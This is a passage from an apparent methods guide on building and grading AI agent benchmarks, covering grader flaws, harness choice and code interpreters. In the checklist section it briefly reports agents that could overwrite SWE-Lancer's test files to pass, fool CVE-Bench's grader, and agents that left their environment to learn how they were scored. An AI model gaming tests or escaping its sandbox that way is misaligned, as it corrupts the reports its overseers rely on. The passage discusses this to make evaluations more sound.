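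Keeping part of the test secret is one defence against contamination. MultiVerse has 396 public tasks and 400 hidden ones. The lead author is the only researcher with access to the hidden tasks, though contractors who take no part in training models also have access. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks and credited only three with any measure against contamination.

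Another defence is to generate new versions of each task, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends. If the numbers in a problem change, a model that relies on memory will give the old answer. The new numbers should be about as long as the old ones, because longer numbers make the arithmetic harder. The PAL experiment put numbers of up to seven digits into school problems, so it can't serve as a test of memory. New numbers also protect against a model that finds the published answer online during a run.

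### What each type of grader misses

**Exact match** compares the model's answer with a stored one. It suits a calculation with one short result, but it can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. MINT reduces this risk by adding the required form to some questions, for example "Output format required: integer." A grader can also reject right answers if it accepts too narrow a range of values. Kirgis and colleagues mention that CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% for this reason.

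A looser version looks for the stored answer anywhere in the model's reply. It tolerates extra words, but it may also accept "not 42" for 42, or a reply that lists every possible answer. Both versions can also give wrong grades when the stored answer is wrong. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a model serves simulated customers by reading and changing a company's database. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from it in which a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others would cost. The model correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The grader failed the reply because it did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer had just cancelled.

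**Unit tests** run the model's program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, so a program can pass and still fail on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench, where models repair bugs in real software. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. One model's repair removed the gaps from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed because the test deleted x and y from the same rows, but it would fail whenever only one value of a pair was missing. In SWE-bench Verified, a version that people checked by hand, wrong repairs can pass on about 5% of the tasks.

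When the task is to change a database, a natural check is to compare its **final state** with the one a correct solution would leave, so the model can take any route. But there may be several correct end states, and a grader that inspects only the relevant records will miss damage elsewhere. This check also ignores what the model says, so a customer service model could cancel the right booking, invent a rule about refunds, and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore scores an agent's actions separately from its statements about company policy.

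**A model as judge** can grade free text, where many answers are acceptable, but it can make mistakes that are hard to notice. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a test of website use, accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A".

Simple agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge with a programmed check on 99 transcripts from a customer-service test. They agreed on 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.09. Its formula is

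κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With κ = 0.09 and observed agreement of 0.74, chance agreement is about 0.71. Two graders that each pass most runs will agree that often even if their verdicts are unrelated. The low kappa doesn't show which grader was wrong, and they may have been checking different things.

MultiVerse uses a program to check the final state and judges to assess the changes to the database, the final reply and whether the model followed instructions. Each judge gives three verdicts, and the majority counts. The majority verdicts agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of audited cases. However, a run has to pass every check that applies, so wrong rejections add up. If three judges each rejected 4% of correct runs independently, only 88% of correct runs would pass.

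### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a three-part checklist for tests of agents (models that act through tools). The first part is task validity, which means that a model can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the model solved the task. The third covers reporting, such as whether the results include statistical uncertainty and human scores.

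Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. The errors made some scores too high and others too low.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | the agent can replace the test files | an agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | scores about 31 points too high |
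| WebArena (using websites) | the grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a browser) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | one agent's score 28 points too low |
| τ-bench, airline tasks (customer service) | some tasks require no change to the database | 38% for an agent that does nothing |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could overwrite the contents without the password and insert a test that always passes. The checklist therefore asks designers to isolate the agent from the answers and tests. In July 2026, agents under test left their environment, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR.

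Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One type of attack uses the command SLEEP to make the database pause. The grader had only searched the database's log for that word, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, whether or not the command ran. This flaw alone had raised scores by 32.5 points.

Two of the most useful checks are easy to do: running the reference solution, which should pass, and running an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, came with results for anything like a trivial agent. *Veritas* (2026) extends these checks by damaging reference solutions, for instance by cutting off the last quarter of a script, to test whether the grader detects the damage. Even undamaged reference solutions failed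 the tasks' own tests on 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, when run in the researchers' environment.

An assessor can tick an item on the checklist because a benchmark's paper describes a safeguard, even if the safeguard failed. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for a correct answer key and for solvable tasks, on the grounds that its designers had verified both by hand. Reviewers later found faults in about half of the airline tasks.

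### The faults in τ-bench

The original τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In some, the customer asks for something company policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The model should look up the booking and refuse. A correct run leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing can also pass these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that printed the whole database did slightly better than the one that returned nothing, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some tasks only required certain text to appear in the reply.

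These tasks do test restraint, because a model that gives in and changes the ticket fails. But passing them doesn't show that the model looked up the booking or understood the rules. The weakness persists in τ²-bench, where *Veritas* identified 24 airline tasks on which the grader can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

Wrong answer keys pushed scores the other way. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who use only the other 26. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the tasks themselves and counted 25 faulty ones. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading. One task, for example, required a cabin upgrade, but the tool for it changed the price and not the cabin.

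When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 tasks they judged faulty, the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the chance that five runs of a task all succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An equal number of tasks remained, so the average on the excluded ones must have been about 1.6%. That score is low partly because the reviewers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they then checked each candidate by hand, and most of the faults they list would stop a competent agent from passing.

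Which tasks are removed as faulty depends partly on who checks them. The two teams agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, a kappa of about 0.64. Both flagged 20, neither flagged 21, and only one team flagged each of the other 9. Language models doing the same job flagged more tasks than either team did. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

Cleaning affects more than the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks and found that agents' confidence matched their results better on the clean ones. This makes sense, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Safety scores also improved for almost all agents, but consistency between runs did not reliably improve.

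However, correcting answer keys doesn't stop an agent that does nothing from passing tasks. Such an agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks. If at least ten of those are among the 26 that remain, it would score higher on the clean set than on the original. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 as τ³-bench and marked the original version as outdated.

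High error rates are common in other benchmarks too. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The review found errors in 68 tasks (34%), and 47 of those errors had remained after an update by BIRD's own team. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test with emotional users, reports that a manual review of all 580 of its tasks before release led to corrections in 101. A person also attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed in every run and solved them with the same kind of tool calls, so those failures were due to the models rather than to faulty tasks.

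## Connecting the model to its tools and setting limits

Once the tasks and the grader are ready, the tester has to choose or build a harness. The choice can change a model's score by ten points or more.

### Three ways to write a call

The simplest format is tagged text, which MINT uses. Any model that can copy an example can use it, so it suited MINT's comparison, which included base models. But a model that omits or misspells a tag loses the turn.

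Structured function calls, which current models are trained to write, put the tool's name and inputs in separate fields, so the harness doesn't have to extract them from prose. But every result has to pass through the model's context before the next call can use it. To put 80 songs in a playlist, for example, the model has to read 80 identifiers and write them all out again, and it may miscopy one.

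The third option is code that calls the tools itself. Suppose a user asks for a playlist of all the songs in their favourites that are no longer available. With made-up function names, the model could write:

```python
for song in get_favourites():
    if not get_song(song)["available"]:
        add_to_playlist("Unavailable", song)
```

The identifiers stay inside the program, so the model never has to copy them. MINT already worked this way, since its search tool and household actions are Python functions. Its first author, Xingyao Wang, and others argued for the format more generally in a 2024 paper that named it CodeAct. CodeAct also works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools and passing calls to them. A harness can offer MCP tools to the model as structured calls or as functions inside an interpreter.

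Running code requires more safeguards, because a program can do anything its environment permits. The harness also has to log the calls the program makes, or the trace will show the code but not the requests it sent.

### Direct calls against code in E-Bench

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of using MCP tools on the same 323 tasks. The tasks take place in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner, each of which has 25 to 33 tools. Each task requires 3 to 221 database changes, and a run passes only if the final changes match the expected ones exactly.

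In the basic version, the models could only call the tools directly. The second version added a tool for running Python code, which could call all the other tools. The models still had no direct access to the database. Eleven models attempted every task three times in each version, and the table shows the average success rate for six of them.

| Model | Direct calls only | With code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
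| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 81.1 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6 | 62.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5 | 47.7 | 13.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 54.6 | 63.9 | 9.3 |

Every model improved, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from third place to first. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9, and the average number of turns fell from 14.9 to 9.9. The model had to stop and write a call much less often, but the simulated services may have handled as many requests as before, because the count excludes calls made inside the code.

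Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with reasoning. The gain was 10.6 points on tasks that involved filtering by several conditions and 7.6 points on those that depended on an exact threshold or boundary. This is fairly weak evidence, because the difference is small and the six categories overlap, with the average task belonging to nearly three of them.

The way the researchers made the tasks may also have favoured code. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them with access to a code tool, and three models with the same tool then checked them. If a task is natural to write as a program, a program is probably also a natural way to solve it. The gain might be smaller on requests written by people.

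### An interpreter that remembers, or one that starts afresh

An interpreter can keep its variables between turns or start empty each time. If it keeps them, a model can load a table once and work on it over several turns. MINT's error messages number the pieces of code in sequence, as in a notebook that stays open throughout the run.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, a small model that plays by writing Python in a live session won the first 2026 milestone prize for open-source entries. The program puts the game's state into Python variables.

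But old values can cause silent mistakes. In the museum example, suppose the model first sets `visitors = 41902`, which is the figure for 2024, and then tries to correct it but writes `visitor = 48317`, with a letter missing. If it now computes `visitors * 17.85`, an interpreter that keeps variables between calls will return 747950.7 with no error. An interpreter that starts afresh on each call will stop with an error, because `visitors` doesn't exist.

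Starting afresh each turn also makes a trace easier to check, since anyone can rerun a single piece of code by itself. But the model then has to repeat its imports and data every turn, which uses tokens and gives it more chances to miscopy something. Keeping the variables between turns seems the better default for long tasks, if the harness saves every piece of code in order. Between runs, though, nothing should carry over. E-Bench gives each attempt a new copy of the database, and MultiVerse runs each task in its own container.

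### Limits on turns, tokens, time and money

The amount of work a model can do in one turn varies, so the same turn limit lets a model do more if it writes code. In E-Bench, a model without code made about four calls per turn on average, while a single program can make hundreds.

A limit on tool calls can penalise thoroughness. When models could only call tools directly, those that made more calls tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.57 across 33 combinations of model and service). Zheng and colleagues suggest that models that made few calls had often acted before they had enough information. When models could use code, the correlation was −0.36.

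Token limits count long reasoning, but models split text into tokens differently, so equal limits allow different amounts of text. How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on how busy the provider's computers are. A spending limit comes closest to what a user cares about, and it can change which model looks best. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday assistant tasks, estimates that GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at $0.19 each and GPT-6 Astra 62.5% at $1.10 each. That is about $0.31 per success for Sol and $1.76 for Astra. The estimates rely on list prices and a guess about which tokens qualified for a discount, so real bills would differ.

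The limit should be high enough that few runs reach it, unless it is itself part of the test. MultiVerse allows 320 model calls per attempt, while its reference solutions use a median of 17 tool calls. Call or token limits, wrong refusals and malformed responses together accounted for only 2.3% of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls on one task in one of the harnesses, so even a limit of 50 might have been too low.

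The harness should also record why each run ended. Yang and colleagues repeat an attempt if the provider, container or grader breaks down. They count the attempt as a failure if the model uses up its budget, overflows its context or writes a call that the harness can't parse. They found that, with the code of AppWorld, an older test with simulated apps, a provider's errors could use up the model's steps and the attempt would still be scored as usual.

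### Long observations and old turns

A search result or a table can be longer than everything else in the context. The harness can pass it on whole, cut it, summarise it or save it to a file that the model can read in parts. Passing it on whole is safest for short runs. If the harness cuts the text, it should add a note that something is missing, because the missing part may contain the answer. A model with a code interpreter can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a program that searches a long table and prints only the matching row.

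The history of earlier turns also grows, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a harness's handling of it can affect scores. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each step.

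OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so we can't tell which change contributed more. The drop that Peleg Pelc and colleagues found on MINT's reasoning tasks is consistent with this result.

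### Failures of format in MINT

Some of MINT's scores reflect whether a model wrote valid tags more than whether it could do the tasks. Google's chat-bison-001 used an average of 4.16 turns per task and lost 2.32 of them because its output had no valid tag. It lost 4.62 of 4.87 turns on coding tasks and solved none, but on household tasks it lost almost no turns and solved 29.9%. The base version of CodeLLaMA-7B lost 3.96 of 4.99 turns on reasoning tasks and also solved none. These zeros don't show that the models couldn't solve the problems.

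The Vicuna models had a different fault. They often wrote a backslash before each underscore, which is a syntax error in Python. Wang and colleagues show a run in which Vicuna-13B had to write a function called `check_subset_list`. Python rejected the name `check\_subset\_list`, and feedback from GPT-4, as the teacher, explained that the backslashes were unnecessary. Vicuna-13B's reply contained an apology and a promise to remove the backslashes, but the new code still had them. The same error occurred in four turns out of five.

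Vicuna sometimes puts a backslash before an underscore, probably because about 15% of the conversations in its ShareGPT training data contain an underscore written that way. This error probably explains why the larger Vicuna did worse than the smaller one. On household tasks, where function names such as `take_from` contain underscores, the 13-billion-parameter model made the error in 87% of tasks and solved 8.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model made it in fewer than 1% and solved 29.1%.

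CodeLLaMA-34B instruct used its own tag, [PYTHON], in every coding task and in no other task. CodeLLaMA's developers had used this tag to produce training data, which is apparently why the model kept using it despite MINT's instructions. The harness rejected about a third of the model's turns on coding tasks. Nearly all of the model's valid proposals also failed, perhaps because the tag was inside the program or because the program itself was wrong.

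A tester could make the harness remove the backslashes or accept the other tag. This would better show whether the model can solve the problem, but the results would be less useful for predicting how it would do in software that makes no such repairs. A good compromise is to count format failures separately, as MINT does, and to state which repairs the harness makes.

### The same model in different harnesses

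Structured calls have made failures like these rarer, but the harness still matters. Yang and colleagues ran 12 models on MultiVerse in a bare loop and in four harnesses that people use for real work: Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw. Each harness has its own instructions and way of presenting tools. On average, the models scored only 0.05 points lower in these harnesses than in the bare loop.

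The average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks where the model had to ask the user for missing information, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three runs and are unlikely to be due to chance. Two runs of the same model in the same harness gave different results on 21.7% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.7 points when comparing averages of three runs on 100 tasks.

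The models' ranking was much more stable. Of 264 pairwise comparisons, 251 came out the same way as in the bare loop, and no model moved more than two places overall. A tester who only wants to know roughly which models are best can therefore use a simple harness, but someone choosing a harness for one particular model has to test the two together.

ShellBench's results are similar, except at the top. Koc (2026) announced the benchmark in November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, with 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 attempts. The current paper has 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The model gets a short request and a workspace, typically with almost 200 files, some outdated or contradictory. To pass, it must meet every correctness and safety requirement.

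The best and worst models were 47.9 points apart in a typical harness, while the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart for a typical model. Among the five strongest models, however, the harness made slightly more difference (9.6 points) than the model (7.9 points). The table gives the percentage of attempts that these five passed.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
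|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

Three different models came first, depending on the harness. All five OpenAI models in the full results did worst in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. But models didn't always do best in their own company's harness. Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes than in Claude Code, and GPT-6.2 Sol did better in Pi and Hermes than in OpenAI's Codex.

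Small differences call for caution. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models under test. The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, although OpenClaw's average was only third among the five harnesses. Koc and colleagues also point out that each harness changes the prompt, the tools and the runtime together, so the results don't show which of these matters.

### A common harness or a tuned one

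In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with an adapter for its provider's features (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison of the standard harness and the adapter, using the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. At the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,100, and 98.6% with the adapter, at about $17,300. At lower efforts, its scores fell as low as 17.5% with the standard harness but stayed at or above 96.7% with the adapter.

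ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every model the same minimal interface. The interface contains all the information a player needs, and a truly general system should be able to manage with it. A common harness also prevents a company from gaining an advantage through months of tuning that its competitors didn't do.

OpenAI objects that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that its products preserve it. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the model under conditions that few users would choose. A common harness can also favor some models over others. MINT used the same tags for every model, but they suited some much better than others.

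The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, and it reached only 38.3%, though on the public games rather than the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, OpenAI reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was far better either way. It would be a mistake to compare one model's tuned score with another's standard score.

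Using the same harness for every model is better for ranking them, while tuning the harness to each model is better for finding out what that model can do. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled, which is the best solution when a tester has the resources to run both tests.

### What others need to repeat the test

A report should state:

- the model's exact identifier, the provider that ran it, the dates and the reasoning effort. In ShellBench, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the median model's score by 9.9 points, more than the typical gap between harnesses.
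- the harness and its version, with the full prompts, the tool definitions, the call format and any repairs to malformed output.
- the interpreter's version and installed packages, whether it keeps variables between turns and whether it can reach the internet.
- every limit, what the harness told the model about it, and what happened when a run reached it.
- how the harness cut or summarised long observations and earlier turns.
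- the number of attempts, which ones the testers repeated or excluded, and why.
- the prices and their date, if the report gives costs.
- the trace and verdict of every attempt that counted.

The ShellBench paper records each harness's version and each model's settings, but it has no final list of the attempts used to calculate its scores. Saved records reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness, and the other 15 remain unchecked. OpenClaw's traces also leave out long tool outputs, so a reader can't see how much text the model received.

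Zheng and colleagues keep E-Bench's tasks and simulated services private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison between direct calls and code. MultiVerse avoids this problem by dividing its tasks into public and hidden sets, so anyone can rerun the public ones.

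## Measuring what a code interpreter adds

Once the tasks, grader and harness are settled, a tester can measure what a tool adds by subtracting the no-tool baseline from the model's score with the tool. MINT doesn't report that baseline.

### The basic comparison

The runs with and without the code interpreter should differ only in access to the tool. The tasks, the grader, the number of attempts and the token budget (the number of tokens the model may use in a run) stay the same. The budget needs particular care because written reasoning uses many more tokens than code. A tight limit may cut off the model without the tool in the middle of a calculation.

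A score can also mislead if answer length isn't reported. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run code as it reasons. It averaged 34.4% on three sets of competition problems and used 1,726 tokens per answer. A text-only model of the same size averaged 44.7% and used 13,831 tokens per answer. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores might conclude that code makes a model worse. The two models also had different training, so this comparison can't isolate the interpreter's effect.

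An average gain can hide losses. If a tool turns G failures into successes and L successes into failures among N tasks, the gain is (G − L) / N. A tool that corrects 20 failures in 100 tasks but causes 15 new ones has the same gain as a tool that corrects 5 and causes none, but the 15 new failures point to a fault that someone could fix. Some results will change by chance, so each task needs several runs.

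### PAL and the choice of baseline

How much a code interpreter adds depends heavily on the tasks. In PAL, the model writes a program and Python runs it. Compared with written reasoning, this raised Codex's score by 6.4 points on GSM8K and by 38.1 points on GSM-Hard, the version with large numbers. Gao and colleagues note that half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8. Python therefore does little there that the model can't do itself.

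GSM-Hard's answer key slightly favours PAL, because PAL's programs produced most of the answers. A program that had solved the original problem by luck could put a wrong answer in the key, which PAL could then match. Such cases are unlikely to explain much of a 38-point gap.

Gao and colleagues also asked Codex to write a program and then work out the result itself, without Python. It solved only 23.2% of GSM8K, so the interpreter adds 48.8 points over this baseline, compared with 6.4 over reasoning in words. The 48.8-point gain shows that PAL's success depends on running the code and not just on a prompt that looks like code. But 6.4 points is closer to what a user gains, because a fair baseline is the best the model can do without the tool, and a user without an interpreter would let the model reason in words.

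The model's best result without an interpreter may come from several attempts at each problem. When Codex tried each GSM8K problem 40 times and its most common answer was taken as final, accuracy rose to 78.0% with written reasoning and 80.4% with PAL, so the gain from PAL shrank to 2.4 points. Voting probably removes many of the random arithmetic errors that Python would have prevented, though it takes 40 times as much compute.

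A tool can also lower the score of a model that writes poor code. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 did better with written reasoning than with PAL, while its successors text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better with PAL.

### Current scores with and without tools

Companies often publish a model's score with tools but not its score without them. Humanity's Last Exam is a common test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on it with tools. That score measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the tools contribute.

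An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page named after the benchmark. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the 7.9-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, "tools" here means web search and page retrieval as well as code execution. The harness also summarised the context every 50,000 tokens and allowed runs of up to three million tokens. The gain is the combined effect of all of these, and search may well account for most of it on questions that test specialised knowledge.

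Competition mathematics isolates the interpreter's effect better, because the answer follows from the question and there is little to look up. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to use Python. The table gives results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. It attempted each problem eight times, with up to 80,000 tokens and 128 tool calls per attempt.

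| Test | Original model, no tool | After training, no tool | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

AIME and HMMT are American school competitions, and the other three sets are harder. The table's middle column helps separate the effect of the interpreter from the effect of training. On BeyondAIME, the trained model beat the original by 16.6 points when it could use Python and by 5.1 points when it couldn't. The interpreter therefore accounts for 11.5 points of the gain and the training for the other 5.1.

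AIME 2025 has become a poor test of how much a code interpreter helps. A mid-sized open model now solves nearly all of it with Python and 89% without, so an interpreter can add almost nothing to a stronger model's score.

### Lin and Xu's argument

These scores show that an interpreter helps, but not whether it lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't or only makes its mistakes less frequent. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that it lets models solve new problems, and offer two proofs.

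The first uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. Lin and Xu idealise it as a "random oracle", a sealed box that returns a random m-bit string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A model with access to the box gets the string in one call, while a model without access can only guess, with a 2^−m chance of being right.

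Suppose that y is a complete solution that contains the string. If the tool model writes y with probability p(y), the same model without the tool writes it with probability

q(y) = p(y) · 2^−m.

The chance of guessing a 256-bit hash at random is 2^−256, or about 10^−77. Lin and Xu define a model's empirical support as the set of outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε. If a solution y has probability p(y) with the tool and q(y) without it, and q(y) < ε ≤ p(y), then y is in the model's support only with the tool.

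A real hash function isn't a sealed box. Its procedure is public, and a model could in principle work through it in text. The second proof deals with this kind of possibility by counting tokens. A program that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens:

```python
for i in range(10_000_000):
    check(i)
```

A model that solves the problem in text has to write something for each case. At ten tokens per case, ten million cases would take 100 million tokens. The 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments would cover about 1,600 cases. For any token limit, there is a larger version of the problem whose solution is too long to write out in text but still fits as code.

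The proofs show that such problems exist, but not how often people meet them, and few users ask for a hash. The second proof is also about methods rather than answers, since Lin and Xu treat two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same core algorithm. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one takes ten million steps, but a model that finds the formula n(n + 1) / 2 can give the answer in one line of text.

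Counting tokens also leaves out running time. A loop over 2^100 cases would never finish, but its code is as short as that of a loop over ten million. Lin and Xu also give the example of a single library call that solves a system of 1,000 equations. The call is short only if the million coefficients are already in a file or a formula generates them. A model that had to type them would use up its token budget in either version.

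Both proofs also assume that a model loses nothing by having a tool. Lin and Xu reason that a model with a tool can still produce whatever the text-only model produces, by never calling the tool. That is true of what the model could do, but having a tool may change what it actually does. Cheng and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME with and without access to Python, before any extra training.

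| Model | Without Python | With Python on offer | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The larger "thinking" model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, almost never called the tool, as the proof assumes. Its accuracy still fell by 8 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 400 runs in each condition the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points if the runs are independent, and the other two models also got worse. Since the model hardly ever ran Python, the cause must be the prompt or some other part of the set-up. Cheng and colleagues think that offering a tool disrupts the model's usual reasoning.

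A tester can check for this with a third condition, in which the prompt describes the tool but every call returns a message that it is unavailable. Lower scores in that condition would show how much merely offering the tool hurts performance.

### Does Python make new problems solvable?

Lin and Xu tested their claim with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which reasoned in text. If Python only made a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, the text model should catch up as k grows. Omni-MATH-512 contains 512 of the hardest problems from a larger olympiad set.

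| Test | Python, k = 1 | Text, k = 1 | Python, k = 256 | Text, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The text model never caught up, though on the AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, the gaps remaining at k = 256 are two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512 gives better evidence, with about 79 problems solvable only with Python and about 9 only without it. Once the model had learned to use Python, it therefore lost little by having it.

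But the Python model also had extra training that the text model did not, so the comparison changes two things at once. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version but didn't use it for these curves. They can point to earlier findings that reinforcement learning in text tends to raise the score at k = 1 and lower it at large k, which would make the original model the stronger baseline at k = 256. At k = 1, however, some of the gap of about 15 points must come from training.

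Bai and colleagues ran the fuller comparison with another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested it with and without Python, both before and after training, on four sets of competition problems. Python raised pass@k in both the original and the trained model, and at large k the original model with Python scored highest. Extra training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Lin and Xu's main conclusion still holds.

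Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly computation. They gave each Omni-MATH problem and an outline of its solution to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated the problem from 1 (no computation can solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The Python model's lead was largest on the highest-rated problems, but at k = 256 it was still about 9 points ahead on problems rated 1.0 to 2.5.

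One of their examples helps to explain how code can be useful on a problem that needs insight. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist with a and b different? The model first reasoned its way to an equation with one unknown, x, which stands for a / (a + b):

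m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

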